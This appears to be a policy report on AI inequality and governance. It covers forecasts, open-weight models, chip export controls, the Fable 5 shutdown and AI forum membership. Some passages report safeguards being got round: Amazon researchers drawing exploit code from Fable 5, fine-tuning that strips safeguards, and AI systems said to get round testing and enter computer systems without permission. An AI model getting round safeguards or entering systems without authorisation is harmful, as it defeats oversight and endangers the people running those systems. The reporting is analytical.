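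Profits can flow abroad even when nobody loses a job. Each subscription to a foreign model sends money to the model's owner, although the buyer may gain more than they pay. A country can also supply minerals to an industry and keep little of the value. Guinea has the world's largest reserves of bauxite, and refiners can extract gallium, a metal used in advanced chips, when they process bauxite. Guinea sends most of its bauxite to China, which produces 99% of the world's gallium.

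Other developing countries earn a lot from the AI boom. Estimates of their share of the world's exports of AI-related goods range from about a third to a half, depending on which goods are counted. China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand export the most among them. AI could therefore bring Malaysia closer to the rich countries while Guinea falls further behind both.

### What the forecasts assume

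The main forecast for Africa is in *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), by an International Monetary Fund (IMF) team. The paper compares a future in which conditions stay as they are with one in which governments improve infrastructure and more people use AI. The World Bank estimates how AI could affect potential growth, meaning how fast an economy can grow when it fully uses its workers and capital.

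| Forecast | Region | Assumption | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schindler and colleagues | Sub-Saharan Africa | Current conditions | GDP about 0.4% higher after ten years |
| Schindler and colleagues | Sub-Saharan Africa | Better infrastructure, wider use | GDP nearly 4% higher after ten years |
| World Bank | Advanced economies | Most optimistic case | Annual growth rises from 1.2% to 3.6% |
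| World Bank | Developing economies | Most optimistic case | Annual growth rises from 4.1% to 4.9% |

For someone who earns $2,000 a year, the difference between the two scenarios for Africa is about $72 a year by the end of the decade. Schindler called the smaller gain "a rounding error". Inter Press Service's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026) gives a 0.2% gain in GDP under current conditions. Down To Earth gives the same figure for productivity rather than GDP, but either gain would be tiny.

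Many such forecasts multiply the share of an economy's work that AI affects by the amount it saves on that work. If AI makes 4% of the work 15% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.6%. A well-known estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu puts the gain for the United States at about this size over a decade. The method leaves out new products and industries, which accounted for much of the gain from earlier technologies, and its results depend heavily on how many people use AI.

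Using this method for 52 countries, the World Bank expects productivity gains in advanced economies to be more than double those in developing ones if current patterns of use continue. About two-thirds of this gap comes from differences in how widely people use AI. If people in poorer countries used AI as widely as those in richer ones, most of the predicted gap would disappear.

In the most optimistic case, developing economies still grow faster than advanced ones, but by a smaller margin than they would without AI. A developing economy that produces half as much as an advanced one would catch up in about 25 years without AI and about 56 years with it, even though both would be richer with AI. Catching up in income per person would probably take longer, because populations grow faster in poorer countries.

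These growth rates are averages for the 2020s, and only three years of the decade remain. If advanced economies have grown 1.2% a year so far, they would need to grow about 9% a year in those three years to average 3.6%. The optimistic case is more useful as a guide to what widespread AI might do than as a forecast for this decade.

According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. The bank's own numbers fall far short of this for incomes. Ten years of growth at 4.9% would make an economy about 61% larger, while a century at 4.1% would make it more than 50 times as large. The claim is more believable for particular services, such as bringing basic medical screening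 to villages that have never had a specialist.

### Do weak capacity and weak influence reinforce each other?

Like Cai and Guan, Okolo and Raji argue that the AI divide sustains itself. They write about the "Global Majority", a group that largely overlaps with the Global South. Poor schooling and expensive computing leave these countries with few AI researchers, and many of the best move abroad. Companies and governments elsewhere then build the models and write the rules to suit themselves, so these countries remain dependent.

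The first half of this cycle, in which weak capacity leads to weak influence, is well supported. Governments need experts to argue about technical standards, and those experts move between countries. Between 2011 and 2024, the United States gained an average of about 197 leading AI researchers and inventors a month, while India lost about 200. The American gain had fallen to 26 a month by 2025, so this part of the cycle may be weakening.

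But AI capacity is not the only source of influence. The European Union has few frontier developers, yet Okolo and Raji themselves describe how its AI Act shapes laws in other countries. A large, rich market can give a government both money for AI research and the power to set rules, without either causing the other.

There is less evidence that weak influence in turn keeps capacity low. Export controls on chips are the clearest example, since a country with no say over them may be unable to buy the chips it needs. For the poorest countries, though, other shortages are more pressing. About half of the people in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and a greater say in setting standards would not change that. The World Bank warns against treating geopolitics as the main obstacle when the limits in many countries are domestic.

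Some countries have also built AI capacity without much power over the rules. Malaysia spent decades assembling and testing chips before one of its companies launched a locally designed AI chip in 2025. Okolo and Raji cite India's growing abilities and AI strategies from the African Union and Southeast Asia as signs of change. The poorest countries are moving more slowly, and by mid-2026 Rwanda was the only low-income country with a published national AI strategy.

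A better test would follow similar countries over time, only some of which gained a real say in export controls or standards. If those countries then built up AI skills faster than the others, the claim of a cycle would be much stronger. The existing evidence fits a cycle that matters for countries like India, which have engineers but need chips. It fits less well in places where clinics have no electricity.

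### Are these harms more certain than loss of control?

Inequality and loss of control both involve present facts and uncertain forecasts. Unequal ownership is a fact, and so are some of its effects, such as tools that fail in Hausa. But the claim that AI will widen the income gap between countries is a forecast, and even its direction could be wrong. The break-ins of 2026 also happened, but whether loss of control will lead to catastrophe is uncertain. People who put inequality first often argue that its harms are certain while loss of control is speculative, but they are comparing present inequality with a future catastrophe and leaving out their own forecasts.

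Countries can benefit from AI they don't own, just as people benefit from flying even though few countries build airliners. Unequal ownership becomes a problem when the owner can overcharge or cut off a customer that has no other supplier. Even if the income gap between countries widens, poor countries may be better off than they would have been without AI, as in the World Bank's optimistic case. A finance minister might accept that outcome, but a foreign minister might not, because relative wealth affects which countries get chips and whose objections count.

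In the earlier ranking of dangers, which used invented numbers, unequal access scored 4.5, behind loss of control at 8. That score assumed a severity of 20, but the evidence gives little indication of how severe the harm is. With a severity of 40, unequal access would score 9 and rank above loss of control. With a severity of 5, it would score about 1. If AI narrowed the gap, its net effect on inequality between countries would not count as a harm.

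This uncertainty matters more for some proposals than for others. Whatever happens to world incomes, a country without an incident response team needs one, and a hospital in Lagos needs to know whether its software works in Yoruba. The return on a global fund for AI is harder to predict. The IMF team's two scenarios for Africa differ by a factor of ten, and much of that difference depends on whether people have electricity and the internet.

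## Whether the remedies conflict

Some remedies for one risk do not worsen the other. Testing medical software in Yoruba makes nobody less safe, and a company that reports break-ins by its AI takes nothing from poorer countries. Other remedies reduce one risk but can worsen the other. Publishing a powerful model lets a country use it without a foreign company's permission, but it also lets criminals use it. A government that restricts chip exports for security reasons also decides which countries can build data centres.

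### Open-weight models

Besides freeing users from a supplier's threats, open-weight models save them money. Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to afford to build a frontier model. The savings appeal even to American companies, and a firm in Accra has more reason to want them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

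The drawback is that developers lose control of the models they publish. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that users can get around a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on their own examples). Developers also can no longer see what the model does. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records of its own runs, but nobody has such records for a model that thousands of people run on their own machines.

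Gruver-Barr and LaForge reply that secrecy is often more dangerous, because outsiders can examine open data and code for faults. But an open-weight developer may not publish its data or code. As the computer scientist James Landay explains in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, a model can have open weights while its training data stays hidden, which would make a secret loyalty much harder to detect.

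The dispute became urgent on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular coding leaderboard. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimates that the lead of closed or American models had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.

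Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then urged Washington not to restrict open weights (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). They argued that premature restrictions would hurt competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, said he had never wanted a ban. He conceded that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies without stopping criminals (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*). He wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

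A closed model's lead of a few months over open ones helps against some dangers much more than others. If a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw in January and an open one can do the same in May, defenders have four months to repair their systems. But in a post for Anthropic, Amodei worries that AI could soon help people turn viruses into weapons, while preparing a defence would take years. A four-month lead would hardly help against that danger. This is a good reason to test the most capable open models for biological dangers before release, but it does little to justify restricting weaker ones.

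Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the White House testing framework leaves out American open-weight models, although officials may review one later if its abilities jump. A later review can't recall weights that are already public. Testing only American models would also miss Chinese ones such as Kimi, so a rule on open weights needs China's agreement. Xi Jinping publicly favours open source, but The Wire China suggests that China may need limits of its own.

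Some members of Congress fear that China is using open models to make other countries dependent on it. The fear is reasonable for future versions, because Chinese companies could stop publishing them. But a downloaded copy keeps working whatever Beijing decides, so an open model gives its maker less power than a closed one.

### Licences and tests

Getting a licence may cost about the same for a model with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. If the tests, lawyers and security for each new model cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in annual sales would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a challenger with $40 million in sales would spend half. Waiting for a licence is also harder for the challenger, which has to pay its engineers while it has little to sell, whereas the large company can keep selling its previous model. Investors know this, so the challenger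 may never raise the money to start.

Exempting small companies, as Anthropic's proposed thresholds would, removes most of this problem as long as dangerous models remain expensive to build. But as methods improve, a company with $40 million in sales might be able to train a dangerous model. The regulator would then have to exempt the model or impose a cost its maker could hardly afford. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would avoid that choice. The company would pay $40,000 and taxpayers or larger companies could cover the rest, though the company would still have to wait for the result.

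Licensing also gives power to whoever grants the licence. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and the government reportedly approved a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could use such a system to hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. The think tank gives no evidence that this has happened, but the criteria are secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is also unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, testers in other countries will need Washington's permission to do their work.

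Published criteria and a right of appeal would therefore make licensing fairer without making the tests any weaker.

### Export controls on chips

An export control requires a seller to get a licence before sending a product abroad. Officials often can't tell whether a data centre in Malaysia will serve a local hospital or secretly pass its chips to a Chinese company, so they judge buyers partly by country. This security measure makes access unequal, because an honest buyer faces extra paperwork and delay when others in the same country might cheat.

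On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department added licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). It had some reason for concern, because investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Considerations other than security also influence these decisions. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed action on Megaspeed to protect relations with Beijing. In January, the department had also made it easier to sell one class of chips to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

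Chip controls might reduce the risk of losing control of AI if they gave the leading companies enough of a lead to slow down safely, but they don't make the companies slow down. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. In July, Huawei showed a cluster of 8,192 AI chips designed to work without American semiconductors, according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*. If China no longer needs American chips, Washington will have less to offer in negotiations over limits on training.

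### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

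Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

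The department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. Lawyers were surprised, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), because the department had long held that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. It had also never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

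Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the threat (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*).

Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders also argued that Fable was not uniquely dangerous, and the government did not publish evidence to the contrary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that some people suspected officials had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon.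 The public record doesn't settle whether the order was a reasonable precaution.

A member of parliament quoted by Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, said British hospitals, companies and researchers were among those who lost access to Fable. Politicians across Europe called for AI that Washington could not switch off. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, objected to reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, expected little short-term economic harm because other models could do most of the same work.

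Christakis is probably right about the motive, since the order also cut off Americans. But losing software harms a hospital just as much when the harm is unintended. If Fable had been far ahead of its rivals, or if hospitals had built it into their daily work, the damage could have been much worse.

Access came back unequally. On 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos to its foreign partners. For at least several days, an American power company could use the best available model for finding flaws in its systems while a foreign one had to wait.

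Anthropic added a safeguard that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised to report malicious activity to the government and work with officials on future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

People who worry about loss of control want somebody to be able to switch off a dangerous model quickly. That was possible in June, but users abroad had no say in the 19-day shutdown. The Atlantic Council article proposes public criteria, a written finding of broad and ongoing harm, notice to Congress within 48 hours, and expiry after 30 days unless the government produces new evidence. These are sensible limits on an American president, but the 30-day limit would not have shortened the June shutdown, and none of the proposals gives foreign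 users a hearing. An international rule could add a duty to warn other governments and, where the danger allows, to keep essential services running.

### A single project or a halt

A single international project would have no rival to beat, so it could spend another year on a safety problem. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits.

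It would also have a monopoly on the technology. If its researchers all missed the same flaw, there would be no independent laboratory at the same level to notice it. The country hosting its computers could seize them by force. Splitting the system among several countries, so that any of them could stop it but none could run it alone, would reduce that danger. The members would still have to decide how to divide the votes. Equal votes might keep the United States from joining, and votes based on money would leave most countries with little say.

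Gruver-Barr and LaForge worry that pausing development would worsen inequalities of power. Under a halt on training runs above a size limit, such as the MIRI treaty's, countries that are behind could catch up as far as the limit, and the leaders could no longer pull ahead by training larger models. But people could keep using existing models, including some whose training exceeded the limit, and nobody could legally train a rival to those. The owners of those models might keep an advantage for decades. A fair halt would therefore need rules on who can use the old models and at what price.

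### Access in return for safety rules

Poorer countries might accept limits on AI if they got something in return. The usual precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections of their nuclear material. In exchange, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and were promised help with it. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

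President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, along with alliances that gave states less need for their own weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, North Korea announced its withdrawal, and the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. Many other members consider the promise of disarmament broken. The treaty gave states without weapons a clear duty that inspectors could check, while the nuclear powers' duty to pursue disarmament had no deadline.

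Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) adapts the idea to AI. The United States and its allies would lead a group of states that commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and using measures such as export controls on AI chips to stop non-members from undermining the arrangement. This improves on the nuclear bargain because the leading states would have to restrain their own companies, but the founders would still write most of the rules.

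Members face the same conflict between safety and independence when they decide what to share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between sharing resources such as computing power, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing financial proceeds. Chips give a country the most independence, but other states may struggle to check how it uses them. Access through a company's servers is easier to monitor but also easy to cut off. Money creates the least danger, but a country that spends it on renting AI still depends on the supplier.

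A country also has to believe that the benefits will last. Suppose it agrees to inspections in return for access to a foreign model, then spends five years building a health service around it. If there is a 30% chance each year that the supplier's government will end the access, the chance that the access lasts five years is only about 17%. The country might reasonably refuse the deal, even if the model is excellent and free.

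The United States has tried something close to such a bargain. In January 2025 it issued a rule meant to give countries and companies access to advanced chips and models if they accepted safety and security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Washington set the terms, which put much of eastern Europe in a lower tier than western Europe. In May, when most of the rule was due to take effect, a new administration announced plans to rescind it. A treaty would be harder to abandon, though states can withdraw from those too.

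The most serious flaw in the nuclear comparison is that the danger comes from different actors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly tries to stop more states from getting the bomb. The states and companies that already lead in AI are the most likely to lose control of it, so an agreement that restricts only the others would leave the main source of danger unrestricted.

Most developing countries also have less to trade than they did in nuclear talks. A promise not to build frontier AI is worth little from a country that couldn't afford to. Such a country can still offer inspections of chips in its data centres, incident reports, minerals or access to its market. India and the United Arab Emirates have much more to bargain with than Barbados.

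AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and reactor fuel usually needs much less enrichment than bomb material. The same AI model can repair a hospital's software or attack it, and anyone who steals the model's weights can copy them, which is impossible with uranium.

A workable bargain would therefore have to restrict the leading developers first and deliver some benefits that the supplier can't take back. Trained staff, local test data and older open-weight models meet that condition and add little danger. Access to the newest models could follow, with a notice period before any cutoff.

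The table gives the likely effect of each remedy. "Concentrated power" includes the power to set rules for others.

| Remedy | Loss of control | Unequal access | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights for less capable models | Little change | Helps | Helps |
| Open weights for the most capable models | Harms | Helps | Helps, but also arms small groups |
| Licensing with public criteria and fees based on revenue | Helps | Little change | Helps slightly |
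| Secret licensing by one government | May help | Harms if foreigners wait longer | Harms |
| Export controls on chips | Helps only if leaders use the time for safety | Harms | Harms |
| Single international project | Helps if rivals stop | Helps if members share widely | Harms unless several states must approve its actions |
| Halt on larger training runs | Helps if states can enforce it | Mixed | Harms unless owners share existing models |
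| Access in return for safety rules | Helps if it restricts the leaders | Helps | Little change if the supplier can still cut off access |

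## Who has been included under each framing

Critics of the safety agenda say that the choice of problem has already determined who negotiates the remedies. They argue that a meeting about unequal access has to include everyone, whereas only frontier developers, the governments that host them and a few researchers are needed to discuss loss of control.

A forum's framing might decide who takes part, in which case safety forums would leave out most of the world whoever ran them. Or framing might have only a minor influence, with participation depending mostly on the host's preferences, rivalry between great powers and the price of plane tickets. The membership of eight forums between 2023 and 2026 gives some indication of which is right, although several press reports listed the members incorrectly.

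### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

Critics often quote a 2024 count by the UN advisory body that proposed the Global Fund for AI. The body checked which states belonged to each of seven international AI initiatives it had picked. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven, and 118 of the UN's 193 members belonged to none.

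The advisory body's sample consisted of the 2019 AI principles of the OECD and the G20; a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich countries; the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention; a 2023 statement by G7 ministers; and the declarations from the first two AI summits, at Bletchley and Seoul. It left out regional initiatives and the UN's own work. A government could therefore be counted as belonging to none of the initiatives even if it had adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and helped write the African Union's AI strategy.

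The number of states that belonged to all seven initiatives means little. One of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so only the G7's seven member states could have belonged to them all.

The count of 118 countries that belonged to none of the seven initiatives is more informative, but it is poor evidence against the safety framing. Only the two summit declarations focused on frontier AI, and the other five initiatives dealt with general principles, economic policy or human rights. Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates seem to have been included only because Britain and South Korea invited them to the summits. Without the summits, about 123 countries would have belonged to none of the initiatives.

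### The summits lose the word "safety"

Britain called its meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023 the AI Safety Summit. Its successors were the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The later meetings dropped "Safety" from the title, and those in Paris and New Delhi were much bigger than the first two.

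#### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain limited the first summit to the safety of frontier AI and chose the guests. Twenty-eight countries, including Britain, signed the final declaration with the European Union. As CSIS explains, British officials justified another meeting on AI partly by pointing out that existing groups either dealt mainly with other issues or consisted of advanced economies. The officials wanted to include countries from every region and income group. Nine of the guests were outside the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

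China's presence mattered most because it meant the two leading AI powers endorsed the same text. It also limited what people could discuss. CSIS notes that the cybersecurity talks covered only criminals and other non-state attackers, although officials in Washington were very worried about Chinese espionage. Britain could hardly invite China and then let the summit turn into an argument about it.

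Most of the civil society groups that came for the summit were not on the guest list, so they met separately at the British Library in London. They included civil rights and labour organisations, many of which thought that the powerful companies attending the summit at Bletchley had taken over the idea of AI safety.

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, Britain held a smaller session on testing models before release. Leading developers, ten countries and the European Union attended, but China, India and the three African guests did not. A government could therefore sign the summit's declaration without taking part in the discussion of who would test what.

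In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on AI risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. They planned for their new safety institutes to share test data and make their testing guidelines compatible. China did not sign, but the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined the voluntary safety commitments that developers made there.

#### Paris and New Delhi

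France and India co-chaired the Paris summit and defined the problem much more broadly. Participants came from over 100 countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a Canadian release of the summit's text. The first of the statement's six priorities was to make AI accessible to reduce digital divides, and another was to avoid market concentration. The second priority included "safe" as the fifth of seven adjectives describing good AI.

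Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* counted 61 signatory countries, including China, India, Germany and France. The numbered list in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* includes Estonia twice, so its total is one too high. Because published totals can contain such errors, about 60 is a safe figure.

Broadening the subject brought in dozens of countries, but the United States and Britain, which had hosted the first summit, refused to sign. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that regulation could hold AI back and that he wanted rules that encouraged the technology. Britain's government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security.

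India's summit went further in the same direction, focusing on development and access. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and China. The declaration consisted mostly of voluntary initiatives, so endorsing it committed governments to very little.

### The network of safety institutes

The governments that built testing institutes after Bletchley formed a network in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Every country on that list except Kenya had been in the small testing session at Bletchley. The founding members did not include China, India or any Latin American country.

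The member institutes chose one another, and they had a practical reason to keep the group small, since two institutes can test a model together only if both have staff who can do it. Much of the work began between pairs of institutes. According to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to attack models together to find weaknesses and to share test data, and Singapore signed an agreement with Britain that November.

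The network later dropped "safety" from its name, as the summits had, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members stayed the same, apparently because members still need a laboratory to be useful.

### Geneva and Shanghai in July 2026

The UN General Assembly opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to every member state. According to Secretary-General Guterres, 111 countries were new to such talks when the Dialogue met in Geneva.

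The figure of 111 is hard to reconcile with the Paris summit. If over 100 of the UN's 193 members were in Paris, at most 92 could have missed it. Both figures can be right if Guterres counted only governments that had joined an earlier agreement, or if some countries were represented in Paris only by a company or a researcher. Either way, most of the 111 had probably heard others discuss AI rules before Geneva, where they had their own seats.

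A universal forum can still give priority to frontier safety. Before the Dialogue, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue work towards a global roadmap. The first part would cover managing AI risks. It would include a common framework for testing frontier models, which the UN's scientific panel would help develop. The plan did not require limiting who could take part.

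Ten days after the Dialogue opened, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where it will be based. China had proposed it. The founding agreement refers to joint contribution, shared benefit and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). At a conference in the city, President Xi Jinping argued that AI should benefit more countries rather than be controlled by a few. Guterres attended the signing, but the organisation is separate from the UN.

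Xinhua names only China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia as members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The full list comes from *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, an article on the car and lifestyle website Supercar Blondie. It includes those six, along with Brazil, Malaysia, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African states, among them Kenya, South Africa, Ethiopia and Senegal. It also includes "Congo", which could mean either of two countries. The list is plausible, but an official one would be better evidence.

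If the list is right, no G7 or European Union member joined, and neither did India, which also wants to speak for developing countries.

### The call for control of frontier AI

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal during the UN General Assembly. The full text and the first list of names are in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders cite recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. They have three main demands:

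1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
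3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The appeal is mainly about loss of control and misuse, but the leaders also say that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. The second demand includes a role for poorer countries in evaluation, which the South Centre and the Global South Alliance both want. Stubb and Støre did not ask for a slowdown, and the appeal is not binding.

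#### Counting the signatures

News reports disagreed about how many countries signed. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman* reported 22 states, but 22 leaders signed, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) also gives 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission.

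Eleven of the first 20 signatories were European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* called Singapore the only Asian country involved, but the official list includes others, such as Bahrain and Kazakhstan. No Latin American or Caribbean country signed at the start.

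Reports also differ on France because its position changed. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* correctly noted that France, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea were absent at launch. France joined on 23 September, the day it convened the Security Council on AI. By 25 September the list on the Norwegian government's website had 26 countries, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), but Britain, Italy and Poland were still missing. Von der Leyen's signature did not commit every EU member. By 20 November 32 states had signed, but not the United States or China.

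### The Paris Call

President Macron gathered about 50 people on 9 November 2026, some of them by video. The meeting continued talks that political leaders and AI companies had held at the G7 summit in Évian in June. Leaders came from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, the UN, the OECD, seven companies and researchers including Bengio also took part. The French presidency's list of participants includes no representative of the European Union.

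Fewer governments signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security than attended. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing a Canadian government statement, lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an early supporter, but Japan isn't on that list. All six had already joined the Norwegian and Finnish appeal.

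Ten companies signed the declaration: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four organisations from outside government and industry also signed: LawZero, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, which work on AI safety, and Ifri, a French institute for international relations. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

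The signatories' main commitment is to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with special attention to cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They plan to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public collection, and to warn each other about serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators, and have ways to shut models down. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

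The liability promise would interest the finance minister of the island whose bank lost its records. But no Caribbean or Pacific country helped make it, and it does not yet specify which court would hear the case. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

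### The record side by side

The table's membership figures count only states and the European Union. The figures measure slightly different things because some of the forums produced a text to sign, and others had members or participants.

| Forum | Main problem | Who chose the participants | Who joined | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | Britain, by invitation | 28 countries and the EU | Caribbean and Pacific island states, most civil groups |
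| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Testing advanced models | The founding members | 9 countries and the EU | China, India, Latin America |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Access, public benefit and trust | France and India | About 60 countries signed | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Development and access | India | More than 80 countries endorsed | No leading AI power |
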